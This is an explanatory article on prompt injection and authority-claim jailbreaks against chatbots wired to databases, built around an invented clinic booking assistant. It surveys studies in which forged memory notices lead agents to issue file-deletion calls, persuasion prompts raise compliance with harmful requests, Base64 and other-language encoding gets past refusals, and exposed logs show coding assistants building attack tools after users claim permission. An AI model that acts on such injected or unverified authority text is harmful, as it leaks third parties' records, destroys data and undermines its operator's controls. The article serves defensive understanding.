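# Prompt injection and authority-claim jailbreaks against chatbots connected to databases

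## How a chatbot reads a company's database

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are overlapping kinds of attack on chatbots. A jailbreak is input that gets the chatbot's underlying model to do what its training or instructions tell it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that the model follows as an instruction against its operator's intent. When a chatbot only converses, a successful attack usually produces offensive or dangerous text. But organisations now connect chatbots to customer records, internal documents and business software, so a successful attacker may obtain somebody else's medical history. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models.

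### The parts of the system

A large language model ("the model") is a program, trained on text, that continues whatever text it receives. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

The model can draw only on its training and its context. The context is all the text the model reads before it answers: the conversation so far, the operator's instructions, and anything the surrounding software has added. The operator's standing instructions come at the start and are called the system prompt. A typical system prompt sets the chatbot's job, its tone and the things it must not do.

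Company data enters the model's context in two main ways. In document retrieval, software searches a store of documents for passages that resemble the user's question and adds the best matches to the context. In a tool call, the model, which only produces text, writes a structured request in a format the developers have set, and the surrounding software carries it out, for example by sending an email or looking up an order. When the tool is a database, the model often writes the query itself in SQL, the standard database query language. Engineers call this text-to-SQL.

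*Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually build a chatbot that reads a database. The software fills in a prompt template with the list of tables and columns and the user's question, then sends the whole text to the model, which writes a query. The software runs that query on the live database and appends the resulting rows to the same text, and the model turns them into a sentence. Frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex reduce this process to a few lines of code. Pedro and colleagues see two dangers in this convenience. Many applications reuse similar templates, so the same mistakes recur across companies, and the chatbots often hold broad database credentials, so a single bad query can reach a lot of data.

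### One question, from message to answer

In this invented example, a clinic has put a booking assistant on its website. One table in the clinic's database has a row for each of its 40,000 patients, with their name, date of birth, telephone number and medical notes. A second table lists appointments. The assistant logs in to the database through a service account, a single login it uses for all users, which can read every patient's row. The system prompt tells the model to help with bookings and to give each patient only their own information.

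Patient number 20417 signs in with her password and types: "When is my appointment?"

1. The website's software receives the message and knows from the sign-in who sent it. It assembles the context: the system prompt, a description of the tables, a line stating that the signed-in patient is number 20417, and her question. A filter could examine the message here, before the model reads it.
2. The model writes a tool call with a query inside it, asking for the date and doctor of every future appointment whose patient number is 20417. Software could inspect the query before running it, turn away anything that would change data, or confine it to the signed-in patient's rows.
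3. The database runs the query. It could apply permissions of its own at this point, but only if the software told it which patient was asking. In this clinic it has the service account's identity to go by and nothing else.
4. One row comes back, and the software adds it to the context. A check could look for a patient number other than 20417, or for text in the row that resembles an instruction.
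5. The model writes that the appointment is on Thursday at half past nine with Dr Osei. A last filter could scan this sentence before the patient sees it.

Nothing has gone wrong here, but only the condition on the patient number kept the other 39,999 patients out of the result, and the model wrote that condition. Without it, the query would still be valid SQL, and the service account would have permission to run it.

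### Guardrails and access control

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a model from giving forbidden output. The clinic can choose from trained refusal, rules in the system prompt, and filters.

Trained refusal comes with the model, whose developer has trained it on many examples until it tends to decline certain requests. This works well for requests that almost anyone would be wrong to make, such as asking for help with a weapon. It works badly for the clinic, where a receptionist might routinely type "Show me the appointments of patient 20418", but answering the same request from a neighbour would breach the patient's privacy.

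A rule in the system prompt can at least be specific to the clinic. But Rehberger (2024) points out in *Trust No AI*, a catalogue of attacks on commercial products, that the system prompt lies within the same trust boundary as the user's input, which is why users can often get a chatbot to print its system prompt, along with any secrets a developer has unwisely put there. A filter runs outside the model and checks text on its way in or out. It may be a list of banned phrases or a second model that looks for problems.

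Unlike all of these, which depend on what the text looks like, access control depends on who is asking. It is a set of rules, enforced by software, about which data each authenticated user may read or change. A user is authenticated after proving their identity, for instance with a password. If patient 20417 asks for the row of patient 20418, the software compares the two numbers and returns nothing, however she words the request. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about these attacks since 2022, made much the same distinction in an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk. He said people often confuse moderation, which keeps a model from saying bad things, with security, which keeps an attack from making it leak private data or trigger the wrong tool.

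Some checks give only partial protection. Suppose the clinic's software allows only queries that read data. That rule holds whatever the patient types, so it would prevent anyone from deleting the tables through the chatbot. It would not protect confidentiality, because a query for all 40,000 rows also only reads data.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The software joins the system prompt, the question and the database rows into a single sequence of tokens, and the model computes the next token from all of it. The model therefore doesn't keep the clinic's rule separate from the patient's message.

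Developers mark each part of the sequence with a role: system, user, assistant (the model's own earlier replies) or tool (results from outside). Model companies train their models to give the system prompt priority over the user's messages and to treat tool results as information, not instructions. The labels have some effect. In *Where You Inject Matters*, a note from the security firm NCC Group, Estévez (2025) saw clear differences in how often injections succeeded on OpenAI's models depending on where in the prompt the hostile text was placed.

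*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a way to measure how much role labels affect a model's internal processing. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. That figure was 83% with every label removed and 85% when the entire conversation was relabelled as a user's message, in which case the probability of "user" was only 2%. The classifier's result depended on how the passage sounded, and the label had almost no effect.

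That detailed case comes from one conversation and one open model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. They also report that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that issues tool calls in a loop, with little supervision) leak private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if models decide how much authority a text has largely by how it is written.

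The clinic's chatbot therefore receives both the rule about patients' own information and the patient's message as text, with nearly equal authority. The same is true of anything that gets into a database row or document it retrieves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) compares feeding untrusted retrieved text to a model with executing arbitrary code.

The booking assistant can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with broad permissions that someone without those permissions gets to use them for him. The patient may read only her own row, but the assistant may read 40,000. If she gets the assistant to write a wider query, she is using its permissions, and the database will record nothing odd because the service account is allowed to read those rows. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whom it is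 acting for. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", since no fix inside the model removes the risk, and that designers should therefore assume that an attacker who can steer the model has whatever access its tools have.

### The two terms and their history

Jon Cefalu, a researcher at the AI company Preamble, appears to have been the first to report prompt injection. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the attack to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, calling it "command injection", and OpenAI acknowledged the report half an hour later. Preamble kept the report private until September, by which time the attack was public. On 11 September, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, to translate a sentence that contained an instruction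 to ignore the request and print something else. GPT-3 followed the instruction in the sentence. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name now in common use, "prompt injection".

Within two weeks, Cefalu made his May disclosure public in a comment under Schneier on Security's *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022). He wrote that he was doing so because of the month's news and because people had begun to use the attack seriously. That December, Selvi (2022) gave the same order of events in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, with Cefalu reporting the attack privately before Goodside demonstrated it publicly.

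In these first cases the attacker typed the hostile text into the model's input, which is direct prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in February 2023. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email, and doesn't need to use the chatbot at all. A patient who types an instruction into the clinic's chat window is attempting a direct injection. If someone instead writes the instruction in the "reason for visit" box of the booking form, the injection is indirect, and it may take effect days later, when staff ask the assistant to summarise the day's appointments.

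The term "jailbreaking" entered common use separately. Greshake and colleagues trace it to the weeks after ChatGPT's release, when users found they could get around its content rules by describing a hypothetical scene in which the chatbot had no restrictions, or by having it simulate a developer mode.

Writers still disagree about how prompt injection relates to jailbreaking. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, objected to people using one term for the other. By his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, whereas prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text, and can't occur without that joining. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024)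 instead treats jailbreaking as one kind of prompt injection, and observes that the words had become nearly interchangeable in online forums.

The distinction matters in practice. Fogel (2025) warns in *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks* that a filter may catch attempts to talk a model into describing a weapon but miss an instruction in a referral letter. In a chatbot connected to a database, though, jailbreaking and prompt injection often coincide. A patient who talks the booking assistant out of its rule about other people's records has jailbroken it, because she got the model to do what its instructions tell it to refuse. She has also used prompt injection, because she did it with untrusted text that the software joined to the clinic's own.

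### Where the comparison with SQL injection holds

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old. In both attacks, text that should be data takes effect as an instruction. A poorly written website builds a database query by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor types into a field, such as one for a name. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can end the intended query and add another, which the database then runs. Developers working with GPT-3 were building prompts the same way, by joining a user's words to a prewritten instruction.

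Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over to language models. With a parameterised query, the developer sends the database a statement with a gap in it and sends the visitor's input separately. The statement's function is already fixed, so the input can fill the gap but cannot become a command, whatever characters it contains. In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one channel for the instruction and another for the data. A commenter pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted the two separately and was still open to injection through the data. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current model designs. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he had already written that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no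 reliable way to beat prompt injection.

David C explains that a database handles instructions and data differently, so a remedy can enforce the distinction, whereas a model uses every token the same way, to predict the next one. Role labels, warnings and special markings around the data don't change that process, so they can make an attack less likely but can't rule it out. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a proper fix. Rehberger also finds no deterministic fix, meaning one that works every time by design. Banning known phrases isn't one, because attackers can keep rewording their instructions.

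Even if the clinic parameterised every query behind its old booking form, that protection does not carry over to a text-to-SQL assistant. In the old form, a programmer wrote the SQL statement and the patient supplied only a value, so parameterising could keep the statement fixed. In the assistant, the model writes the statement, and an attacker can influence what it writes. The resulting query can be dangerous even when it is valid SQL with no syntax tricks, because it can request the wrong rows. Pedro and colleagues got several real applications to run harmful queries or act on poisoned records.

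### What an attack success rate measures

An attack on a model may fail once and work minutes later, because the model usually picks its tokens with some randomness, whereas an SQL injection attack on a website should keep working until the owner closes the hole. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts they judge to have succeeded, or the share of targets against which they judge the attack to have succeeded within a stated number of attempts. The rate means little without the number of attempts, the target and the scoring rule.

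The number of attempts matters because an attacker can try again. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, an early study of GPT-3, noted that random variation in the output favours the attacker, who needs to succeed only once. Suppose that an attack on the booking assistant works 2% of the time and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries is then 1 − 0.98^*k*, which is 2% for one try, 64% for fifty and 87% for a hundred. Two researchers could therefore truthfully report 2% and 87% for the same weakness in the same assistant. Real tries are not independent, so the chance over many tries may be higher, because attackers learn from failures, or lower, because some refusals hold however often the attacker repeats the message.

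How often a model complies with harmful requests depends on the attack as well as the model. Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models from 2025 on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The models complied 0 to 4% of the time when the requests were made directly or with standard jailbreaks. Under a new attack they designed, the three GPT-5 models complied 17 to 52% of the time and the other three more than 80%. They also cite earlier work in which human testers who could adapt their attacks had success rates close to 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. A low compliance rate on a fixed list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to a patient attacker with a new idea.

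Those StrongREJECT figures measure harmful text, as most jailbreak research does. A second experiment by Ye and colleagues is more relevant to a company with a database. They asked an agent to summarise a web page while it had access to a file of secrets, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded the file to an outside server. Ordinary injections hidden in the page succeeded 0 to 2% of the time, except against one model, where they succeeded 26% of the time. The new attack succeeded 56 to 70% of the time.

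Testers have to decide what counts as a leak. The booking assistant might write a query for every patient, and the software might reject it. The assistant might disclose a single neighbour's appointment, or all 40,000 records. It might also invent a convincing patient, which a judge who reads only the conversation would score as a leak. To tell real records from invented ones, the tester has to compare the answer with the rows in the database.

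## Claims of authority

Suppose patient 20417 returns to the booking assistant and types that she is the clinic's administrator and needs Thursday's full appointment list. The model can't check her claim because it has no staff directory and no way to see who is typing. Only the website's software can identify the account she signed in with.

Her sentence is an authority claim, an unverified statement in the model's context that the speaker has some role or permission. The software's line about who is signed in is evidence against her claim, but the model receives both as text and has to infer which to follow. Administrators at this clinic may sometimes test the site from a patient's account, so her claim could be true. If the model refuses, it is making a sensible guess, and a more convincing story might lead it to comply.

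A report that an authority claim "worked" may mean any of three things. The model may have accepted the role in conversation and begun to treat the patient as a colleague. It may have changed what it will write, perhaps by describing the layout of the clinic's tables after first declining to. Or the patient may have gained real access, because the model wrote a wider query and the software ran it. One of these does not necessarily lead to another. If each patient had separate permissions, she would get only her own rows even if the model called her the administrator. This clinic has only its service account, so what she can read depends on who the model judges her to be.

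### A role accepted without access

Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, found that some models accepted a user's false claim to be their developer but did not appear to grant any access as a result. They told each of five models that the user was one of its developers. ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and Mistral ran in their ordinary chat interfaces, and Llama 3.2 ran on a Windows computer. None accepted the claim on its own. Abbas and Xu then asked the models to write questions that would tell a real developer from an ordinary user. Where a model agreed, they answered its questions using public documentation and detailed engineering explanations prepared elsewhere, then checked whether it accepted the claim.

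Claude declined to write the quiz because it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT wrote one but said it still could not verify the user, since good answers show knowledge and not identity. Qwen and Mistral declared the user "verified", and Qwen welcomed the user back and offered to help with the codebase. Llama also eventually accepted the user as its developer.

Unlike a bank that asks security questions over the telephone, Mistral had no record against which to check the answers to its questions about an undisclosed dataset and private deployment details. The same model generated the questions, set the standard for a convincing answer, assessed the answers and announced the result. Harder questions wouldn't help, because a well-read stranger, or one using another chatbot, can still produce a convincing answer. Abbas and Xu call the outcome "conversational false authentication".

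Abbas and Xu then asked Qwen and Mistral whether the verdict unlocked anything, and both said it gave the user no hidden mode, additional tools or relaxed safety rules. This is weak evidence about a chatbot that holds company data, because the models were only describing what they would do, and Abbas and Xu had not connected them to any private records. They also asked Llama for specific secrets, including internal network addresses and API keys (the passwords that programs use with one another). Llama refused, even though it had accepted the user as its developer.

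Llama's output did, however, include claims that it could see much of its own hidden state, such as its sampling settings and the servers it ran on. Some of these claims described cloud infrastructure, although the program was running on the Windows machine. Abbas and Xu treat the claims as invention, but a tester with only the transcript might have recorded them as a leak.

Abbas and Xu report one outcome per model and don't count repeated runs, so their results are only weak evidence of which models would pass reliably. The paper is more useful for its account of how a harmless verdict could become a harmful one. Many applications summarise a conversation and save the summary for later. If the user is described there as a verified developer, a later step may treat this as established fact, though its only source is the model. Abbas and Xu did not observe this. They propose that only an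 outside authenticator be allowed to change a user's recorded role, and that no text from the user or the model be allowed to create or upgrade one.

### Authority and harmful text

There is much more evidence on whether the apparent status of the person asking changes what a model will write. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, May 2026) reports on 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and are among their makers' smaller models.

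Every conversation asked for help in making one of six regulated substances. Meincke and colleagues sampled the substances from official US lists, ran a pilot, and kept only those that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, which left room for persuasion to make a difference. Because of this selection, the absolute rates are a poor measure of how readily these models give out drug recipes in general.

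The study tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the study. For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context without the principle. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type. Another model graded every answer as no compliance, partial compliance (naming the chemicals but withholding quantities or temperatures) or full compliance.

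Two human raters agreed well with the grading model (correlation of about 0.73). They checked 70 conversations, according to Dolan's *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (2026). Dolan describes the headline rate as compliance "in some capacity", so it seems to include partial answers.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt added | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request first | 47% | 83% |
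| Social proof | A remark that others commonly do this | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A family tie | 23% | 45% |
| Authority | A famous scientist as the person asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | A deadline | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | More effort by the user on the model's behalf | 24% | 31% |
| All seven | | 35.3% | 51.3% |

The increase appeared in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and was statistically significant in 19 of them. The result about persuasion is solid, but Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* slightly overstates it by saying that a persuasive prompt more than doubled the odds of compliance. The compliance rate rose by slightly less than half, and the odds (the ratio of compliance to non-compliance) rose by a factor of about 1.9.

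The authority test differed from a patient claiming to be an administrator. In the example Meincke and colleagues give, the model plays a chemistry student who sees Marie Curie standing beside a woman the student has never met. The stranger asks how to make the substance in the control prompt, and Curie asks in the persuasive prompt. The authority belongs to a character in the scene. The user never claims a role or a permission, and there is no login that could contradict such a claim. Because both prompts contain the scene, the ten-point rise reflects who asks within it, and any effect of the fiction itself is already included in the 25% baseline.

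The study measured whether models produced harmful text. None of the models had access to anyone's records, and the guardrail tested was trained refusal, not a system prompt rule like the clinic's.

The unity test used a very similar scene, but the person asking was either a stranger or the student's sister. Knowledge at Wharton reports that, for one steroid, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 6% of requests from the stranger and 66% from the sister. A sister has no professional standing and cannot authorise anything, yet she raised compliance by 22 points across the whole study, compared with 10 for Curie. Meincke and colleagues warn against using such figures to rank the principles, because the results depended heavily on how they worded each one. Still, the comparison makes it doubtful that rank had any special effect. A familiar person in an ordinary situation may simply have made the request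 look innocent.

Meincke and colleagues' best guess is that persuasion works on models because they learn from text in which people defer to experts and return favours, and because developers then train them further on human ratings, which reward polite and cooperative answers. Persuasion still worked when the models could reason first, although their reasoning sometimes identified the tactic. In the praise test, one model's reasoning described the user as trying to flatter it. Two of the researchers told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when a model detects the attempt. For the scarcity test, they eventually placed the deadline in a long list of dull technical details, where it attracted less suspicion.

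An earlier pilot, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found larger effects, and people still quote its figures. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, an older model that does not reason before answering, and raised compliance from 33% to 72% overall. Authority in that study meant an endorsement, in which the user said that somebody had promised the model would help. The model agreed to insult the user 32% of the time when that person knew nothing about AI, and 72% of the time when the person was a famous AI developer. The researchers attributed the smaller effect in 2026 to the newer models and the more serious request.

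Persuasion techniques that work on people do not always work on models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested a technique in which someone asks for too much, is refused, and then makes the smaller request they wanted all along. The smaller request was for a critical opinion about a type of institution, so this study also tested the text that models produce. Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the larger request, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. The technique also lowered compliance on Claude Haiku 4.5 and made no significant difference on GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash. All seven of Cialdini's principles had raised compliance on these last three models.

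### Authority and tool calls

For a company with a database, a model that makes the wrong tool call is a more direct concern than one that writes harmful text. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested whether a forged notice could get agents to delete files. The agent looked after a workspace, had a deletion tool, and consulted a memory of saved notes before acting. One genuine note was an instruction to preserve the files. Leong added a forged instruction to purge the project directory, written as a notice from a higher authority. The system prompt instructed the agent to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion.

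Leong counted a trial as an execution if the model issued a properly structured call to the deletion tool. The tool was simulated, so no files were deleted. The tests therefore measured attempts at a destructive action rather than harmful text or leaked records.

The largest test used one fixed notice on 45 endpoints, with at least 150 trials on each. An endpoint is a model as served by a provider under a particular name. The vulnerable endpoints issued a deletion call in 40 to 100% of trials with the notice. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro issued one in every trial, against baselines of 0%, 36% and 62%. Leong defines the baseline as the same notice without its authority heading, though the paper's introduction describes it more loosely as a run without the forged notice. Under the stricter definition, the heading accounts for all of GPT-4.1-mini's deletion calls but only 38 percentage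 points of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 100% rate.

In more than 2,400 trials, Anthropic's endpoints never deleted anything in response to an explicitly forged notice. Leong also tried five increasing levels of claimed authority on two models, without success in 300 trials. But when Leong removed the claims of authority and put the deletion third in a list of mundane tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued the deletion call in 69.3% of trials.

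One fixed notice may be unusually good or bad at its job, so Leong also wrote 50 varied ones and ran each ten times on 29 endpoints. From the same 14,294 valid trials, Leong reports three different averages, depending on what counts as an execution:

- 1.21%, counting only a call that names the protected directory, which was the rule Leong fixed before collecting the data;
- 12.9%, also counting a call to delete a parent directory, meaning a folder that contains the protected one;
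- 20.2%, counting any deletion call at all, wherever it points.

The gap arose because none of the 50 notices named a directory, so the models had to choose one. Most of those that went ahead chose the whole workspace, which contained the protected files. The original rule counted each of those calls as a success for the guardrail. Leong had two other models read what the agents wrote in these trials. In 94.4% of the trials, both found that the agent had reported deleting the workspace, a parent directory or all files. In 62.1%, both also found that it had said or implied that the protected directory was safe.

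The middle figure seems the most reasonable of the three, since deleting a folder normally deletes its contents. But Leong chose that rule after seeing the data, and the simulated tool never specified what deleting a parent folder would do. The clinic would face the same problem when scoring its own tests. If it counted a leak only when a query named the neighbour's patient number, it would miss the query that fetches all 40,000 rows.

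The averages also hide large differences between endpoints. By the middle rule, eight of the 29 never issued a call that would have removed the protected files, while GPT-4.1-mini did so in response to 46 of the 50 notices. In a separate test on 15 models, Leong used newly generated notices and a system prompt that allowed only reading and explicitly prohibited deletion. The models issued a deletion call in 132 of 7,500 trials, and GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of those. Because both the notices and the system prompt had changed, the low figure can't be attributed to the prohibition alone.

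### How far to trust these figures

In the October 2026 revision of the paper, Leong withdraws much of the first version and asks readers not to cite that version for its headline results. The most striking of these came from a keyword search, which scored GPT-4.1-mini as detecting the fabricated authority in 98.7% of trials and deleting the files in 99.3%. This suggested that the model recognized the false claim and complied anyway, but it had mostly used the keywords to say that it saw no sign of fabrication. When Leong repeated the test and had two other models judge the full responses, at most 1 of 150 treated the claim as fabricated.

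The first version had also given the 1.21% figure without the results under the other two scoring rules. It incorrectly stated that Leong had notified the companies concerned and had released the code, data and prompts. The revision withdraws both statements.

Leong is an independent researcher and the sole author. The data and code are still not public, and no one else has replicated the results. Leong reached the commercial models through an institution's gateway and can't confirm that the model requested was always the one that answered. Some endpoints also behaved very differently from one month to the next. GPT-5.4 went from 100% in July to 0% in August, though Leong had changed the script and the wording in between. The exact percentages are therefore provisional. Leong's comparisons between wordings are more informative, particularly where the rest of the set-up stayed the same.

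### What authority wording adds

A forged notice both claims authority and asks for an action. To learn whether the claim affects the chatbot's response, a tester has to remove the claim and keep the request.

Leong did this with a casual note from a colleague. The note mentioned no role, protocol or priority, and gave only the reason that the directory held old scratch files. The ten endpoints tested each deleted the files in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. Six of them, including both Claude models, did so more often after this note than after the forged notice, which each had obeyed in at most 40 of 150 trials. Two endpoints often deleted files even after a maintenance note that requested nothing, GPT-4.1-mini in 84 trials and GPT-4.1-nano in 79.

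In this control, the system prompt permitted deletion and no stored note contained an instruction to preserve anything, so deleting scratch files at a colleague's suggestion was arguably the agent's job. But the agent's willingness to delete files after a friendly note means that the main result, in which it deleted them after an official-looking notice, doesn't show that it deferred to authority. The agent may just act on whatever its memory contains.

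On GPT-5.5, an overt show of authority made the attack less effective. The full notice, with its headings about overrides, never worked. A calm request for routine maintenance, with no authority claim, worked in 84% of trials, and a polite version that mentioned prior approval through the normal channels worked about as often (80.7%). This fits what Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan about detected tactics. It also helps explain how an endpoint can score zero on a test of loud impersonation and still comply with a quieter attacker.

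Claimed authority clearly increased deletion calls in one test, the one that most resembles the clinic. The system prompt gave the assistant read-only access and said that it could not use its deletion tool. A user explicitly asked for the deletion in every condition, and only the stored note varied. When the note claimed that the assistant's permissions had been temporarily raised, the assistant made a deletion call in 53 of 150 trials. When a note of the same length gave an operational reason for the deletion, it made none in 150. It also made none when the note forbade deletion or when there was no note.

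So a reason may be enough when no rule forbids the request, but when one does, the attacker may need to claim that the rule no longer applies. The booking assistant has such a rule, and "I am the administrator" is a claim to be exempt from it. The evidence is narrow, though. GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of the 53 calls, GPT-5.1 made the other three, and GPT-5.5 made none. Leong tested only one prohibition and one request, which was to delete files. These trials don't show whether a claimed exemption would get a model to read out a stranger's records.

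Leong instructed ten endpoints to examine such claims before acting on them, and seven then deleted nothing. GPT-4.1-mini's behavior depended on how Leong phrased the instruction. Under one wording, it described the notice as suspect in 141 of 150 trials and deleted files in 6. In a longer version, Leong asked whether the claims looked authentic or fabricated, then told the model to carry on with the user's request. Under this version, it never called the notice suspect, and it deleted files every time.

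The instruction also produced false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cast doubt on a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials. It could not check that note any better than the forged one, and the request to look for forgeries was probably enough to cause the false alarms. If a clinic relied on such an instruction, its assistant might well accuse real receptionists of fraud. Leong argues that any check that must hold whatever the model does has to be outside the model, and built a prototype on that principle.

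### What attackers have typed

The studies so far describe experiments. In August 2026 Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of real attackers' logs from coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. These assistants write programs and run commands for the user, and they save a record of what the user types. Talos collected the logs from attackers who had left them exposed.

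Talos found little technical ingenuity in the jailbreaks. Most of the time, it reported, an attacker simply said "I'm allowed to do this" and the model complied. Claiming to own the equipment was often enough. Other attackers described their work as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find its security flaws, or as a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition on practice machines.

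In one case, an operator was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The assistant objected that people on one of the lists, taken from another company's customers, had never signed up to hear from his site, and called the plan close to phishing. When the operator said the addresses belonged to his own former users, the assistant withdrew the objection completely and added an explanation he hadn't offered, that the other companies' names on the files were probably internal labels. Talos found that the operator's own descriptions of the data contradicted this.

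Another attacker, who was building a chatbot to defraud people, wanted to avoid arguing with the assistant in every session. He saved a statement in its memory that all targets were "pre-approved", and an instruction to drop ethical refusals. Each new session then began with the authorisation already in the context. Abbas and Xu describe a similar danger, in which an unverified claim enters memory and later passes for an established fact, but here the attacker wrote the note himself.

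The claims didn't always work. Some assistants refused to test a company's systems without proof of permission, and asked for the address of a bug-bounty programme or a written statement of scope. One operator's assistant refused to run an exploit against a live website until it saw written authorisation, but in other conversations it helped him with password attacks after he said the server was his. A man who controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions met growing resistance from his assistant, but only after it had built him the basic attack software. Another attacker switched to a model without safety training after being refused.

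These logs are the best available sign that plain authority claims work outside the laboratory, but they don't show how often, because Talos doesn't report how many claims attackers made or how many failed. The sample includes only attackers careless enough to leave their logs where researchers could find them, and they may not be typical. Cisco also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming findings, although Talos also describes the refusals.

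The assistants gave these people attack software and helped them use it against third parties. None of the cases involved a customer persuading a company's chatbot to open the company's own database. The two kinds of system also differ in how well their operators can check a user's claims. The maker of a coding assistant generally has no record of who owns a given server, so it has little evidence beyond the user's word, and an honest security tester will say much the same as a criminal. The clinic has the patient's sign-in, so it doesn't need to rely on her word.

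## Other languages, fiction and verse

If the booking assistant rejects patient 20417's claim to be the administrator, she could ask for the same appointment list in Zulu, as a scene in a play, or in rhyming couplets. These versions change only the form of the request and, unlike the authority claim, give the assistant no reason to help her. Researchers have still repeatedly turned refusals into answers this way.

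### Why form matters

A model's refusal training covers a much narrower range of text than its initial training. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) suggested that refusal training fails in two ways, which they called mismatched generalisation and competing objectives. Later researchers still build on this explanation.

Mismatched generalisation means that the model understands more kinds of request than its refusal training covered. Wei and colleagues' clearest example used Base64, a standard code that writes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had apparently learned to read Base64 from its training text, and could follow instructions written in it. It had probably never seen a refusal in Base64, and it answered harmful requests when the researchers encoded them.

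"Competing objectives" means that a model's aim of being helpful conflicts with its aim of refusing harmful requests. In one attack, the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. Companies penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, and an instruction about opening words looks harmless, so GPT-4 followed it. A refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the forbidden answer became the most likely continuation. When the researchers replaced the agreement with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

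Wei and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and another 317 that GPT-4 and Claude had both refused. The attacks succeeded on all 32 and on more than 96% overall. Any answer on the forbidden topic counted as a success, whether or not it was accurate. These rates are for harmful text from models of early 2023 and are weak evidence about today's models.

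Mismatched generalisation has held up better as an explanation than the numbers have, though researchers still treat it as a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent, but adds that nobody yet understands well why safeguards fail under particular attacks. The paper tries to refine the explanation by looking at which domains of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) set out to confirm it by combining techniques that a model can resist one at a time, since a combination should lie further from anything in the refusal training than its parts do.

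Mismatched generalisation can explain almost any successful attack in an unusual form after the fact, but it can't be used to predict whether Zulu or rhyme will work better on a given model. It also concerns trained refusals, whereas the clinic depends mainly on a rule in its system prompt. Such rules probably have the same problem, because a model also learns to obey system prompts from examples, and no set of examples covers every way of asking. Wei and colleagues didn't test this.

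### Other languages

In 2023 developers claimed that safety training in one language carried over to others. Wei and colleagues thought the success of harmful requests encoded in Base64 was a reason to be cautious about this claim. Other researchers soon got past refusals by translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have relatively little text for a model to learn from. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the established examples of mismatched generalisation. A model can learn enough of a language from the web to understand a request while being trained on few refusals in that language.

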